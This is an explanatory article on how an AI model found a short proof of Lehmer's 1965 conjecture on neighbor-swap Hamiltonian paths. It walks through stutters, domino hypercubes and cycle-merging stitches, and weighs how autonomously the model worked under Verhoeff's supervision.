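# Claude Opus 5.5's shorter proof of Lehmer's 1965 permutation conjecture

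## What did Lehmer conjecture in 1965, and how much was known before 2026?

In 1965, the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer conjectured that one can go through all the arrangements of a row of objects, some of them identical, by swapping two neighbors at a time, with only small detours.

In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the ideas for a proof of under 30 pages within a few hours. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, had by then spent about half a year on a far longer proof with the help of earlier models. *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs* (Verhoeff, 2026) presents the short proof, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

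### From bell ringers to Lehmer's question

IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), a news report on the proof, describes six dancers in different costumes standing in a row. At every step, two neighbors trade places. The dancers can pass through all 720 possible orders without repeating one, and English bell ringers of the seventeenth century already had a method for doing this, called the "plain changes".

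With three bells the recipe gives 123, 132, 312, 321, 231, 213. Bell 3 moves left through the pair 12, a swap turns 12 into 21, and bell 3 moves back to the right. One more swap restores 123, so the sequence forms a loop. With four bells, bell 4 moves across the row once for each of the six orders of the other three, which makes 24 orders, and the same method works for any number of bells. Programmers like such sequences because each arrangement differs so little from the one before that a program can reuse most of its previous work.

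Now suppose two of the dancers wear green, two wear blue and two wear yellow. Swapping two dancers in the same color changes nothing the audience can see, so only swaps between different colors count. Each visible arrangement corresponds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the old orders, which leaves 90 arrangements. Plain changes no longer helps, because it would pass through each of them eight times.

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stand for the colors. A *word* is one arrangement of the colored objects, such as 001122, and its *signature* lists how often each color occurs, here (2,2,2). A signature with counts k₀, k₁, … that add up to n has n!/(k₀! k₁! …) words. The *neighbor-swap graph* of a signature S, written G(S), has these words as its points, and a link joins two words when swapping two adjacent, different colors turns one into the other. A *Hamiltonian path* is a route along the links that visits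 every point exactly once, and a *Hamiltonian cycle* also returns to its start. Plain changes is a Hamiltonian cycle for the signature (1,1,1,1,1,1).

### Why a perfect route can fail

Identical objects can make a Hamiltonian path impossible, even with only four objects. The signature (2,2) has six words. Four of them form a square, listed in order around it as 0101, 0110, 1010 and 1001. The word 0011 is adjacent only to 0101, and 1100 is adjacent only to the opposite corner, 1010. A Hamiltonian path would therefore have to start at 0011 and end at 1100, or the reverse. But a path between those two words can pass through only one of 0110 and 1001, so it misses the other.

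For longer words, a counting argument can rule out a Hamiltonian path or cycle. An *inversion* is a pair of positions in a word where the larger number is to the left of the smaller one. The word 0101 has one inversion and 1100 has four. Swapping two different adjacent numbers changes the order of only that pair, so every swap raises or lowers the number of inversions by one. Call a word even or odd according to its number of inversions. Every link in the graph then joins an even word to an odd word, so every route alternates between the two. A Hamiltonian cycle can therefore exist only if there are as many even words as odd ones, and a Hamiltonian path only if the two counts differ by at most one.

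The signature (4,2), with four 0s and two 1s, has 15 words, of which 9 are even and 6 are odd. A route that alternates between even and odd words without repeats can fit at most seven even words around the six odd ones, so it misses at least two words. A closed route misses at least three.

The size of the surplus can be explained using words called stutters. Any word can be split from the left into pairs of adjacent positions, called *dominoes*, with one color left over at the end if the length is odd. A domino is a *double* if its two colors agree and *mixed* if they differ. A *stutter* is a word whose dominoes are all doubles. The signature (4,2) has three stutters: 110000, 001100 and 000011.

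Any word that is not a stutter has at least one mixed domino, and flipping the leftmost one gives another non-stutter. For example, 001001 splits into 00|10|01, and flipping the domino 10 gives 000101. Flipping the same domino again restores the original word, so the non-stutters form pairs. Since a flip is a swap, each pair has one even word and one odd word. The stutters have no partners, and they are all even because two doubles of different colors contribute either no inversions or four, and a leftover color at the end contributes none or two with each double. The even words therefore outnumber the odd words by the number of stutters. Verhoeff credits this pairing to Frank Ruskey, who published it in 1992.

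One can count stutters by treating each double as a single object. For (4,2) there are two 0-doubles and one 1-double, which have three arrangements. The dancers in three colors give three different doubles and so 3! = 6 stutters. With four objects in each of three colors, there are 90 stutters among 34,650 words, and no perfect route exists. A stutter can include at most one color that occurs an odd number of times, so if two or more colors do, there are no stutters and this obstruction is absent.

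### The conjecture and its detours

In the *American Mathematical Monthly*, Lehmer proposed accommodating the surplus by letting the route step from a word to one of its neighbors and come straight back. Such a side step is called a *spur*, the word it leaves from is its *base*, and the neighbor is its *tip*. A *Lehmer path* visits each base twice and every other word once. Lehmer conjectured that every neighbor-swap graph has such a path.

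A spur is only one swap long, and each base may carry only one, so the route cannot use spurs to cover a whole region of the graph that it has missed. But Lehmer did not ask for as few spurs as possible, nor did he say which words should be the tips, so anyone who wanted to prove the conjecture had to decide where the spurs should go.

The question reached a wider readership as exercise 53 of section 7.2.1.3 in Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard multi-volume treatise on algorithms. Knuth grades his exercises by difficulty on a scale that runs to 50. He gave this one M46, a grade he keeps for unsolved research problems.

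### Verhoeff's reduction of 2017

Verhoeff had met the problem while choreographing a line dance in which colored outfits stood for the symbols. In 2017 he proposed placing the detours so that the tips are exactly the stutters. No closed walk can have fewer tips, because removing all the tips leaves a plain cycle, which has equally many even and odd words, so the tips must account for the entire surplus.

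The remaining task is to find a Hamiltonian path or cycle in the *non-stutter graph* N(S), which is the neighbor-swap graph G(S) with the stutters removed. Verhoeff showed that any such path or cycle yields a Lehmer path of G(S). His proof relies on being able to attach each stutter to a different non-stutter.

In every stutter with at least two colors, two different colors sit side by side, either in neighboring dominoes or in the last domino and the leftover color. Swapping them breaks a double and gives a non-stutter, so each such stutter is one swap away from the route.

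No word is one swap away from two different stutters, so each base carries a single spur, as Lehmer's rules require. To prove this, suppose the objects of each color are numbered from left to right, as the first 0, the second 0, the first 1 and so on. Objects of the same color never swap, so they keep their order, and each swap reverses the order of just one numbered pair. Two different stutters must have some pair of doubles in opposite orders, as 0011 and 1100 do. Both 0s come before both 1s in the first word and after them in the second, so four numbered pairs have changed order, which takes at least four swaps. But a word next to two stutters would put them within two swaps of each other.

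The signature (4,2) is small enough to do by hand. Here is a Hamiltonian cycle through its 12 non-stutters:

101000 → 100100 → 100010 → 100001 → 010001 → 001001 → 000101 → 000110 → 001010 → 010010 → 010100 → 011000 → back to 101000.

The stutter 110000 is attached to 101000, the stutter 000011 to 000101, and the stutter 001100 to either 010100 or 001010. The full walk takes 12 steps around the cycle and two more for each of the three spurs, 18 in all.

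For the six dancers in three colors, there are 90 words, of which 6 are stutters and 84 are not. Verhoeff's recipe therefore gives a dance of 84 + 2 × 6 = 96 steps. The drawing that IO+ published with its report shows a dance of this length, with six detours, that returns the dancers to where they began. An appendix to Verhoeff's 2026 paper lists a suitable cycle of 84 words that a patient reader can check by hand.

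Having set the stutters aside, Verhoeff reformulated the conjecture to state that N(S) has a Hamiltonian cycle for every signature with at least two colors, apart from two families in which only a path exists. This is stronger than Lehmer's conjecture, which requires only a path and allows tips other than the stutters. A proof of the reformulated conjecture, together with the paths in the two exceptional families, therefore proves Lehmer's, but a counterexample to it might not have disproved Lehmer's.

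### What was settled and what was open

By 2017 mathematicians had settled the conjecture for most kinds of signature. The cases depended on the number of colors and how many of them occur an odd number of times.

| Colors | Colors with an odd count | Best route through the non-stutters | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | none | cycle | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| two | one | path only | Verhoeff, 2017 |
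| two | two | path only | Eades, Hickey and Read, 1984 |
| three or more | two or more | cycle, but path only for (2k,1,1) | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| three or more | none or one | unknown | nobody |

The first exceptional family consists of signatures with two colors, at least one of which has an odd count. They have no cycle because the route must visit a word with only one neighbor. This is the sorted word that starts with a color of odd count, such as 00011 for the signature (3,2). Its second domino is mixed, so it is not a stutter and the route has to visit it. The only possible swap in a sorted two-color word is where the colors meet, so the only neighbor of 00011 is 00101. A cycle needs one link to arrive at 00011 and another to leave it, but a path can start there and needs only one.

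Grzegorz Stachowiak's 1992 theorem covers the largest share of cases with three or more colors. If at least two colors have an odd count, the neighbor-swap graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, unless the signature is (2k,1,1) or a reordering of it. These cases have no stutters, so the cycle visits every word without a detour. The theorem includes the bell ringers' case, where all the objects are different, for three or more objects. The short proof of 2026 uses Stachowiak's theorem without reproving it.

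The second exceptional family consists of the signatures (2k,1,1), which have an even number of 0s, one 1 and one 2. Stachowiak had already shown that they have no Hamiltonian cycle, and Verhoeff gives a shorter argument that again counts even and odd words. For example, (4,1,1) has 30 words. The 1 comes before the 2 in half of them and after it in the rest. The only way to cross between the halves is to swap the 1 and the 2 when they are adjacent. The adjacent pair can stand in five places among the four 0s, so there are five crossings.

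In the half where the 1 comes first, changing the 2 to a second 1 turns the 15 words into the 15 words of (4,2). This doesn't change any inversion count, because a 1 to the left of a 2 is not an inversion. So this half has 9 even words and 6 odd ones, a surplus of three. The words where a crossing begins are all even, since each 0 to the right of the adjacent 1 and 2 forms two inversions, one with each.

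A Hamiltonian cycle would visit this half in separate stretches, each starting and ending at a crossing. Each stretch would therefore begin and end on an even word and, because even and odd words alternate, would contain one more even word than odd. This half has three more even words than odd, so the cycle would need three stretches. Each stretch uses one crossing to enter and another to leave, so three stretches would need six crossings. There are only five, so no Hamiltonian cycle exists.

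The same argument works in the general case, because a cycle would need 2k + 2 crossings and only 2k + 1 exist. The argument depends on the surplus of even words. Parity alone shows only that a cycle must cross an even number of times, which it could do by leaving one crossing unused. A path does not have to return to the half where it started, so it needs only 2k + 1 crossings. Hamiltonian paths do exist in these signatures, and each of them uses every crossing.

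That left the signatures with three or more colors and at most one odd count. Among signatures with three or more colors, these are exactly the ones that contain stutters. The smallest is (2,2,1), with 28 non-stutters and 2 stutters, and the dancers' (2,2,2) is another. A computer or a patient person can find a cycle for any one small signature, but the conjecture covers all signatures.

Verhoeff made partial progress in 2017 by proving that in the open case the non-stutters always have a *disjoint cycle cover*, a set of separate loops such that every non-stutter lies on exactly one of them. For (2,2,2) his construction gave six loops. He also sketched a single cycle for the family (2j,2,1), for which E. J. van Duijnhoven had found a different construction in a bachelor's project in 2013.

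Joining the loops into one is harder than it looks. To merge two loops, one removes a link from each and connects each end of one removed link to the matching end of the other. This works only if each end is one swap away from its match. Small examples have plenty of such pairs of links, but a proof has to guarantee, for every signature, that the loops contain the links it removes. This is difficult because many of the loops come from Stachowiak's theorem, which establishes that a cycle exists but not which links it uses.

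### Opperman's attempt

Max Opperman took up this plan in his December 2024 master's thesis at Eindhoven, *Proving Lehmer's conjecture*. He set out to merge the loops of a cycle cover case by case and wrote software to carry out the construction. On the software's accompanying page, *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*, he states that the project proves both Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture and Lehmer's original one.

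Verhoeff regards the thesis as incomplete because Opperman does not establish that all the links he needs for merging are present. In Verhoeff's example, Opperman treats a link he needs as the same link as one he has shown to be present elsewhere. If one strips the last two colors from the words at the ends of the needed link, what remains ends in a color with an even count. For the other link, it ends in a color with an odd count. The two links are therefore different, and the merging step is unjustified.

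Opperman reports that his program fails on the signatures (2,2,1,1,1) and (3,3,3,2) because it uses incorrect cross edges, the links that reconnect two loops. This failure resembles the problem in Verhoeff's example, but it is weaker evidence against the written argument, which Verhoeff's example addresses directly. Both signatures have three colors with an odd count, so Stachowiak's theorem already guarantees them a cycle, and the failure could be a fault in the program alone.

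This kind of gap leaves Opperman's proof that the loops merge incomplete, but it does not show that they cannot be merged. Verhoeff's 2026 paper uses none of the thesis and describes the theorem as still open, to his knowledge, in the refereed literature. He had returned to the problem in March 2026, this time with help from AI models.

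## Which AI model found the shorter proof, and how independently did it work?

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026, found the two central ideas of the short proof. Verhoeff says it found them autonomously, and the evidence supports this. But people chose the problem, told the model what kind of proof to look for and checked what it produced. The proof also depends on theorems that Stachowiak and Verhoeff had proved years before.

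Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model performs about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report released the same day, lists mathematical and scientific reasoning among the areas where the model improved on Opus 5. Anthropic adds that the model is still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

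Opus 5.5 was a commercial product, priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Verhoeff had also used Fable 5.1, which came out a few weeks earlier. By Anthropic's own rating, he therefore already had a model of roughly the same general ability when Opus 5.5 was released.

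### Half a year with earlier models

In the acknowledgments of his 2026 paper, Verhoeff thanks Anton Bakker for challenging him to return to the problem in March, when Claude Opus 4.7 appeared. "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well," Bakker told him. Verhoeff answered that he did not believe it at all. Two years earlier, AI had seemed to him like a child at research-level mathematics. The discussion that followed was more mature than he had expected, and he kept working on the problem.

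Bakker is a sculptor. On the website of Bridges, a conference series on mathematics and art, he writes that he has used technology for 40 years to analyze patterns in his art and his business. His mentor was the late Koos Verhoeff, a computer scientist and artist who, Bridges (2013) notes, was Tom Verhoeff's father. All three exhibited together at the Bridges (2012) conference. Bakker and Tom Verhoeff later wrote a paper on software that searches lattices of points for attractive linked shapes, and Bakker based one of his sculptures on a shape it found. So the challenge came from a family friend who had long programmed for mathematical purposes, not from a specialist in Hamiltonian cycles.

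The date is a little uncertain, though the proof doesn't depend on it. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* puts the general release of Opus 4.7 on April 16, not in March. The conversation may have taken place before the release, or Verhoeff's memory may be off by a few weeks, in which case his "half a year" with the models was closer to five months.

Verhoeff used the newest Claude model available, moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and, shortly before the end, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are dated May 28 and July 24. He calls the progress slow. He first tried to merge the loops of a cycle cover, as Opperman had, and later split the words by their last colors, which led to a large case analysis. By September the long proof and its Lean version were complete.

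He describes that proof as a close collaboration between himself and the models. He also thanks other, unnamed participants in this stage of the project and staff of the university's Supercomputing Center, who let him use its machine Spike-1.

### The September brief

Opus 5.5 came out just as the long proof was finished. Verhoeff reports that the project then took up the problem again and intentionally changed the brief. The new one asked for a proof that was both short and elegant, for a look at the patterns of failure, and for a survey of representations that nobody had tried yet.

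The model began with what Verhoeff calls a study phase, in which it proposed treating a word as a sequence of dominoes and asking what happens if one allows only swaps inside a domino. The words then fall into separate sets, which Verhoeff calls *hypercubes* and news reports call "blocks". Each hypercube consists of the words that have the same colors in each domino, in either order.

For example, in signature (2,2), the words 0101, 0110, 1010 and 1001 all have one 0 and one 1 in each domino, so swaps inside the dominoes lead from any of them to any other. These four words form the square described earlier as an obstacle to a perfect route. These swaps cannot change the other two words, the stutters 0011 and 1100, because both of their dominoes are doubles. In the model's picture, the stutters are exactly the hypercubes that consist of a single word.

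A hypercube with two or more mixed dominoes has an obvious Hamiltonian cycle, so the new picture gives a set of cycles that covers the non-stutters whenever every color occurs an even number of times. The model found that it could join these into a single Hamiltonian cycle for some small signatures of this kind. This was evidence that the idea might work, but a proof has to show that the cycles can be joined for every such signature. The model's second idea does this by selecting swaps that connect all the hypercubes without using any word twice.

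These have a known structure, unlike many of the loops in Verhoeff's 2017 cycle cover. In a hypercube, one can choose the cycle and therefore which links it contains.

### Hours for the idea, days for the paper

IO+ reports that the two core ideas came within a few hours, while Verhoeff writes in his acknowledgments that the model had come up with a simple proof within "a couple of hours". The two accounts could describe the same event, since someone who has both ideas can see how the proof will go in the all-even case. But the case with one odd color needs further arguments, and Verhoeff does not say when the model found them.

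His longer account, in the introduction to the paper, makes clear that the first few hours were not the end of the work. The model developed its lead into two theorems, one for signatures with no odd color and one for signatures with exactly one, over several rounds in which multiple agents worked on the proof. An agent here is a copy of the model with a task of its own. Verhoeff lists four kinds of work in these rounds:

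- writing out the argument;
- recomputing every construction independently;
- attacking the proof in search of errors, which he calls adversarial red-teaming;
- refereeing it by hand.

In the last item, "by hand" may mean either that a person read the proof or that an agent went through it line by line without running a program. Verhoeff places it among the multi-agent rounds, which favors the second reading, but he does not say so explicitly.

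After the rounds, the project rewrote the proof in the paper's notation, and two other AI systems helped program and formalize it. Verhoeff doesn't say how long any of this took, but if nobody in the project had the model before its release, the work from the first request to the finished paper took at most eight days, from September 22 to September 30. So "a few hours" fairly describes how long the discovery took, but not how long it took to produce a proof that Verhoeff was willing to put his name to.

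### Who asked the model?

IO+ and *AI in de wiskunde*, a short Dutch article by Baijens (2026), both report that Verhoeff asked Opus 5.5 to start afresh. In the acknowledgments, however, Verhoeff credits Bakker with asking the model for a simple proof from scratch.

Bakker probably made the request. The two news reports both go back to a press release that Eindhoven University of Technology published on October 8, so they do not confirm each other. In the acknowledgments, which are older, Verhoeff himself thanks Bakker specifically for making the request. A press office could easily have shortened "Bakker asked, in Verhoeff's project" to "Verhoeff asked", but it is hard to see why Verhoeff would credit a friend with a request he had made himself.

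There may also have been two requests. Bakker may have typed a short question and received the outline of a proof, and Verhoeff may then have set up the longer study with its three-part brief. The paper does not say whether Bakker's request and the brief were the same message.

This affects how independently the model worked, as well as who gets credit. If Bakker opened a fresh conversation on his own account, the model probably had little more than the problem statement. If the request went to a model already working inside Verhoeff's project, that model might have been able to open half a year of notes and programs.

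### Did the model see the long proof?

Verhoeff told IO+ that he had not given the model the long proof as a starting point. According to the Dutch version of the report, IO+'s *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot grootmeester* (2026), the model received only the challenge of solving the problem "vanaf nul" (from zero). The paper partly supports this, since Verhoeff writes there that the short proof uses nothing from the long one.

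That statement means that no step in the proof relies on a result from the long route. The model may still have known how the long route had gone, and the brief's instruction to "study the failure patterns" suggests that it knew something. The failures might be the places where the long route had run into trouble, or the gaps in earlier attempts such as Opperman's. They might also be small signatures on which a simple construction breaks down, which the model could have found for itself by computing examples. In the first two cases, it would have needed some record of earlier work.

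The instruction to survey untried representations is harder to explain away, because the model needed some account of what people had already tried. It could have learned part of this from Verhoeff's 2017 paper and Opperman's thesis, both public, but the long route was unpublished. Most likely, the model did not have the text of the long proof but did have a description, perhaps a brief one, of approaches that had failed or become unwieldy.

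Such a description of failed approaches would have been useful, because someone who knows that splitting words by their last colors leads to a huge case analysis can save time by starting elsewhere. But it would not have supplied the approach that worked, the partition into hypercubes, which Verhoeff says the model proposed.

The long proof splits the words by their last colors, and the short proof also sorts words by last color when one color has an odd count. This overlap doesn't establish that the model copied the long proof, because Verhoeff had already used the device in 2017. The model could have taken it from the published paper or thought of it unaided.

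The model could also have been trained on the earlier work. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website about its models, lists user data among Opus 5.5's training data (Anthropic, 2026), and Verhoeff had discussed the problem with Claude models for months. No source suggests that those conversations became training data. If they had, they would have shown the model the long route, which lacked the idea that made the short proof possible.

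Verhoeff had a proof by September but does not record whether anyone told Opus 5.5 that the conjecture was true. This matters because a solver who knows that a proof exists has good reason to keep going after a failed attempt. Anthropic describes this effect in its account of Claude's result on the Riemann zeta function. Claude was skeptical of its own finding at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

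### How much did people direct the work?

Verhoeff told IO+ that the short proof, unlike the long one, was "produced autonomously". But in his paper's authorship note, he writes that he set the project's direction, made all the mathematical and editorial decisions and "supervised every session".

The two statements are compatible only if "decisions" has a narrow meaning. According to the same note, Opus 5.5 found both central ideas, so Verhoeff cannot have been the one who thought of looking at hypercubes. He presumably means that he decided what to pursue, accept and publish. "Supervised" is just as vague, since it could describe someone who reads the output after the model has finished or someone who interrupts every few minutes with a suggestion.

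He also described to IO+ a cycle in which a model produced something, people checked it, and a new question went back to the model. He was explaining how the supercomputer Spike-1 had helped to complete the proof, and Spike-1 ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that turned the argument into programs. His description is therefore better evidence of how the proof was finished and checked than of how much people steered its discovery.

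The clearest human contribution to the discovery was the brief, which asked for new representations and for a short, elegant proof. The idea that succeeded was a new representation, and the second request gave the model a reason to abandon any approach that was turning into another long list of cases. The brief did not mention dominoes or hypercubes, but it indicated what sort of idea to look for. Verhoeff, who had spent months on the longer proof, was in a good position to give that advice.

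The project changed both the model and the way people posed the question at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the success. Verhoeff mentions only one earlier attempt to have a model solve the problem from scratch. That attempt, in March, yielded nothing useful, and he does not say how he worded the request. He also does not mention giving the September brief to Fable 5.1, which would have been the natural comparison.

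Verhoeff's paper includes no prompts or transcripts, which would answer most of these questions. It also omits how many agents took part, how many attempts failed, what the work cost, and whether the model could search the web. The model must have had some way to run computations, since it tested its idea on small signatures. Anthropic's account of the zeta result, by contrast, lists what 60 agents did: two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first paper. A similar breakdown for Lehmer's problem would show whether the hypercubes were the model's first idea or the one success among dozens of failures.

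Opus 5.5 is commercially available, so other people could give it the problem again and see how often it finds a proof. They would have to block its web access, because Verhoeff's paper is now online and gives the answer.

On the available evidence, "autonomous" is a reasonable word for the step from the brief to the two ideas. Nobody involved claims to have suggested the hypercubes, and Verhoeff, who had worked on the problem on and off for years and would have had the best claim to them, credits the model. The word fits the whole project less well, since people set the task and decided whether the result was good enough.

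### What the model took from earlier mathematicians

The model was looking for a Hamiltonian cycle through the non-stutters, the target Verhoeff had set in 2017, so "from scratch" cannot mean without earlier mathematics. The model also observed that the stutters are the words that no swap inside a domino can change, which suggests that it was already working with Verhoeff's version of the problem, not Lehmer's.

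The short proof also relies on Stachowiak's 1992 theorem. The theorem settles some signatures outright, and it supplies some of the cycles that the proof needs when exactly one color has an odd count.

Many of the techniques are also older than the proof, and Verhoeff traces their origins. The method of merging two cycles by exchanging a pair of links comes from Stachowiak. John Conway, Neil Sloane and Allan Wilks merged many cycles in 1989 by following a *spanning tree*, a set of connections that links everything together without forming a loop. Petr Gregor, Torsten Mütze and Jerri Nummenpalo used the same pattern in 2018 for a short proof of another theorem about Hamiltonian cycles. The back-and-forth route through a hypercube also goes back to Conway, Sloane and Wilks, and Verhoeff had used it in 2017.

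Even the hypercubes were already known. Swaps at fixed, separate places in a row generate a parabolic subgroup, and the sets of words that these swaps connect are its *orbits*, so Verhoeff lists the hypercubes among the parts of the proof that have antecedents. IO+ writes that the model came up with the division into blocks independently. This is best understood as meaning that the model independently applied a standard construction to a problem where, as far as Verhoeff knows, nobody had used it in this way.

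The paper does not state whether the model knowingly drew on these works. It may have encountered them in training and combined them, or it may have arrived at the same techniques without connecting them to their authors, in which case someone added the references while preparing the paper. A human mathematician's proof would raise the same question, and few people would call it less original for using a known way to merge cycles.

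To Verhoeff's knowledge, the particular choice of swaps that joins the hypercubes is new, as is the proof of the all-even case that follows from it. He also considers the proof's handling of Stachowiak's cycles new when one color has an odd count. The short proof picks one word in each of these cycles where every possible Hamiltonian cycle has to use a suitable link, so it can join the cycles without any other information about them.

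## How does the shorter proof work when every color occurs an even number of times?

The short proof first shows that the non-stutter graph has a Hamiltonian cycle whenever the signature has at least two colors and every color occurs an even number of times. Verhoeff proved this for two colors in 2017, but the case of three or more colors was open. The argument starts with many small cycles that together visit every non-stutter once, then merges them until one remains.

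### Words as rows of dominoes

The word 021201, from the dancers' signature (2,2,2), splits into the dominoes 02|12|01, all of which are mixed. A swap inside a domino reverses it and leaves the others unchanged. Each domino has two possible orders, so these swaps connect 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 words. The words are the corners of a cube, and the swaps are its edges.

A word with r mixed dominoes belongs to a set of 2ʳ words that differ only in the order of the two colors within each mixed domino. Recording each mixed domino's order as one bit makes these words the points of an r-dimensional hypercube, where an edge joins two words that differ in one bit. The hypercube is a square when r = 2, a single edge when r = 1, and a single word, a stutter, when r = 0.

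Verhoeff describes each hypercube by its *skeleton*, the list of its dominoes, ignoring the order inside each domino. The words 021201 and 202110 both have the skeleton 02|12|01, so they lie in the same hypercube.

All other swaps exchange two colors across the boundary between neighboring dominoes, and they always lead to a different hypercube. If the two dominoes are ab|cd, with b and c different, the swap gives ac|bd. The left domino now holds a and c instead of a and b, so the skeleton has changed. Since swaps inside dominoes stay within a hypercube, all connections between hypercubes come from swaps across boundaries.

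When every color occurs an even number of times, no hypercube has r = 1. The plan requires this, because a hypercube with r = 1 is two words joined by one edge and has no cycle. Each color occurs twice in every double of that color and once in every mixed domino that contains it, so a color with an even total lies in an even number of mixed dominoes. If a word had exactly one mixed domino, each of that domino's two colors would lie in exactly one mixed domino, which is an odd number. Every non-stutter therefore has at least two mixed dominoes, and its hypercube is a square or larger.

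### How two cycles become one

Stachowiak's exchange of links merges two separate cycles. Suppose the first cycle contains the edge ab, the second contains the edge cd, and the graph also has the edges ac and bd. Replacing ab and cd with ac and bd produces a single cycle that goes from a to c, all the way around the second cycle to d, across to b, and around the first cycle back to a. Edges positioned like ab and cd are called *parallel*.

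The short proof obtains parallel edges from cycles of four words, which Verhoeff calls *stitches*. To make one, choose a swap across a boundary and a mixed domino that does not touch that boundary. The swap and the flip of the domino move different positions, so their order does not matter, and performing them alternately traces a loop:

001010 → 010010 → 010001 → 001001 → back to 001010.

The first and third steps swap positions two and three, across a boundary. The other two steps flip the last domino, and each is an edge of a hypercube. Merging removes these two edges and keeps the two swaps. The flipped domino is mixed in all four words, so a stitch never contains a stutter.

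To merge many cycles, the proof treats each hypercube as a point and each stitch as a connection between two points. If the stitches form a spanning tree, they can be applied in any order, and each one joins two cycles that are still separate. Each stitch also removes one edge from each of its two hypercubes, and that edge must be on the cycle at the time, so two stitches cannot remove the same edge. The proof therefore has to choose stitches that form a tree and never use the same hypercube edge twice, and it has to find a cycle through each hypercube that contains all the edges the stitches will remove.

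In *A Short Proof of the Middle Levels Theorem*, Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo (2017) dealt with similar conditions in a graph of bit strings. They merged cycles using loops of six strings. Each loop takes two edges from one cycle and one from the other, so they had to show that the loops share no edges and that the pairs of edges taken from the same path do not interleave. A stitch takes one edge from each cycle, so the edges only need to be distinct. *On the central levels problem* (2019) had already used loops of four, selecting them along trees so that no two share an edge.

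### A cycle through each hypercube

Finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a hypercube is easy, but finding one that contains a prescribed set of edges can be hard. Lü and Wu proved in *On the Complexity of Extending Prescribed Linear Forests to Hamiltonian Cycles* (2026) that deciding whether such a cycle exists is NP-complete, even when the prescribed edges form separate paths that together touch every point. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem.

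The short proof avoids the difficulty by using *rungs* for nearly all its stitches. A rung is an edge that flips the rightmost mixed domino of a word. A hypercube of dimension r has 2ʳ⁻¹ rungs, and each word is on exactly one of them.

Lü and Wu cite two earlier theorems that come close to what the proof needs. Dvořák showed that a Hamiltonian cycle can contain any set of at most 2r − 3 edges that form separate paths, but there are always more rungs than that. Fink showed that a Hamiltonian cycle can contain any set of edges that touches every point exactly once. This covers the rungs, but in some hypercubes the cycle must also contain one edge that is not a rung. Verhoeff's paper proves directly that a cycle can contain all the rungs and any one further edge.

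For the cube 02|12|01, one such cycle is

021210, 021201, 022101, 022110, 202110, 202101, 201201, 201210, and back to 021210.

The last domino flips at every other step, so the cycle uses all four rungs. Between flips, the first four positions move one step at a time around the square 0212, 0221, 2021, 2012, going around it once in total. These steps alternate between words ending in 01 and words ending in 10, and the walk returns to its starting word because the square has an even number of corners.

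The same method turns a cycle for any hypercube into one for the hypercube with one more dimension. We go around the smaller cycle and cross a rung at every point. To include a particular edge that is not a rung, we choose a smaller cycle through the corresponding edge, which is possible by induction, and start the walk so that the last domino is in the right order when we reach that edge. The induction starts with a square, whose only cycle contains all four edges.

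Verhoeff calls these routes boustrophedon cycles, after the way an ox turns at the end of each furrow. The best-known example is the binary reflected Gray code, a list of all bit strings of a given length in which neighbors differ in one bit. Mütze (2022), in *Combinatorial Gray codes*, traces the name to a 1953 patent by Frank Gray, a physicist at Bell Labs, though the idea is much older. One bit of the Gray code changes at every other step, as the last domino does here.

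A much more general theorem of Conway, Sloane and Wilks also gives Hamiltonian cycles in hypercubes. As Mütze states it, the theorem covers products of irreducible Coxeter groups, which are groups generated by reflections. Independent flips of r dominoes form the simplest product of this kind. The short proof has to control which edges the cycle contains, so it does not rely on the theorem.

### The signature (4,2) by hand

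The 12 non-stutters of (4,2) form three squares. In the table, the words of each square are in the order of its cycle.

| Square | Contents of the dominoes | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00, 01, 01 | 000101, 000110, 001010, 001001 |
| B | 01, 00, 01 | 010001, 010010, 100010, 100001 |
| C | 01, 01, 00 | 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100 |

The stitch shown earlier, with the words 001010, 010010, 010001 and 001001, merges A and B. It removes the rung between 001010 and 001001 from A and the rung between 010010 and 010001 from B. The two swaps across the boundary take their place and give a cycle of eight words:

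000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 100010, 100001, 010001, 001001.

A second stitch, with the words 010010, 100010, 100100 and 010100, brings in C. It removes two edges that flip the first domino, one between 010010 and 100010 in B and one between 010100 and 100100 in C. In their place come the swaps that join 010010 to 010100 and 100010 to 100100. The result is

000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, 001001.

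This is the Hamiltonian cycle given earlier for this signature, starting from a different word, so the three stutters attach as spurs in the same places.

Square B has lost two edges, one of them a rung. In general, a hypercube may lose many rungs, but the proof ensures that it never loses more than one edge of any other kind.

### Choosing swaps that share no word

Trial and error is enough to find suitable stitches for three squares, but the theorem needs a rule that works for every all-even signature. The model's second idea provides most of the stitches at once.

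Among the words that end in 01 or 10, each rung joins t01 to t10, where t is the part before this last domino, so each rung corresponds to one shorter word t. If a swap across a boundary turns t into another word t′, then t01, t10, t′10 and t′01 form a stitch, which removes the rungs of t and t′. Two such stitches use the same rung only if the swaps they come from share a word.

Choosing the right swaps among the shorter words is therefore enough to link the longer ones. Each swap must cross a boundary, no two swaps may share a word, and together they must link all the hypercubes of the shorter signature in a tree. Verhoeff's Lemma 18 states that such a set exists for every signature of even length.

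The edges can form a tree without ever meeting because each point of the tree is a whole hypercube, and two swaps can lead to the same hypercube while using different words in it.

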